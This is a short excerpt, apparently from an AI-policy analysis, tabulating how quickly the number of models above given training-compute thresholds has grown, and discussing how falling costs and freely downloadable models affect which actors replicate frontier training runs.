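| Training compute | First model listed | Later count | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | Late 2019 | 33 models by July 2022 | 33 months |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4, March 2023 | 33 models by mid-2025 | About 27 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok-3, February 2025 | About 30 models by the start of 2027 (projected) | About 23 months |

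The last row is a projection by Epoch AI, which also expects more than 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2030. Higher costs have not slowed the spread of large training runs so far. But a few rich companies account for many of these models, so the table is weaker evidence about how many actors can afford to train one.

Both readings can be true, because one is about keeping up with the leaders and the other is about reaching a fixed level of ability. Which matters more depends on what the forecast is for. A country defending its networks against the newest models needs to stay close to the frontier, so even a year's lag could be serious. If the concern is that an unskilled group could train a model able to break into a poorly defended company, the frontier is less relevant, because that ability has a fixed cost that more actors can afford each year.

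Falling costs make more actors able to replicate a frontier training run, but the availability of free models may make them less likely to try. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models for free, so a startup has little reason to spend $167 million on matching V4-Pro unless it needs control over the training. If Chinese developers stopped releasing their models, the number of attempts could rise quickly even if costs stayed the same.
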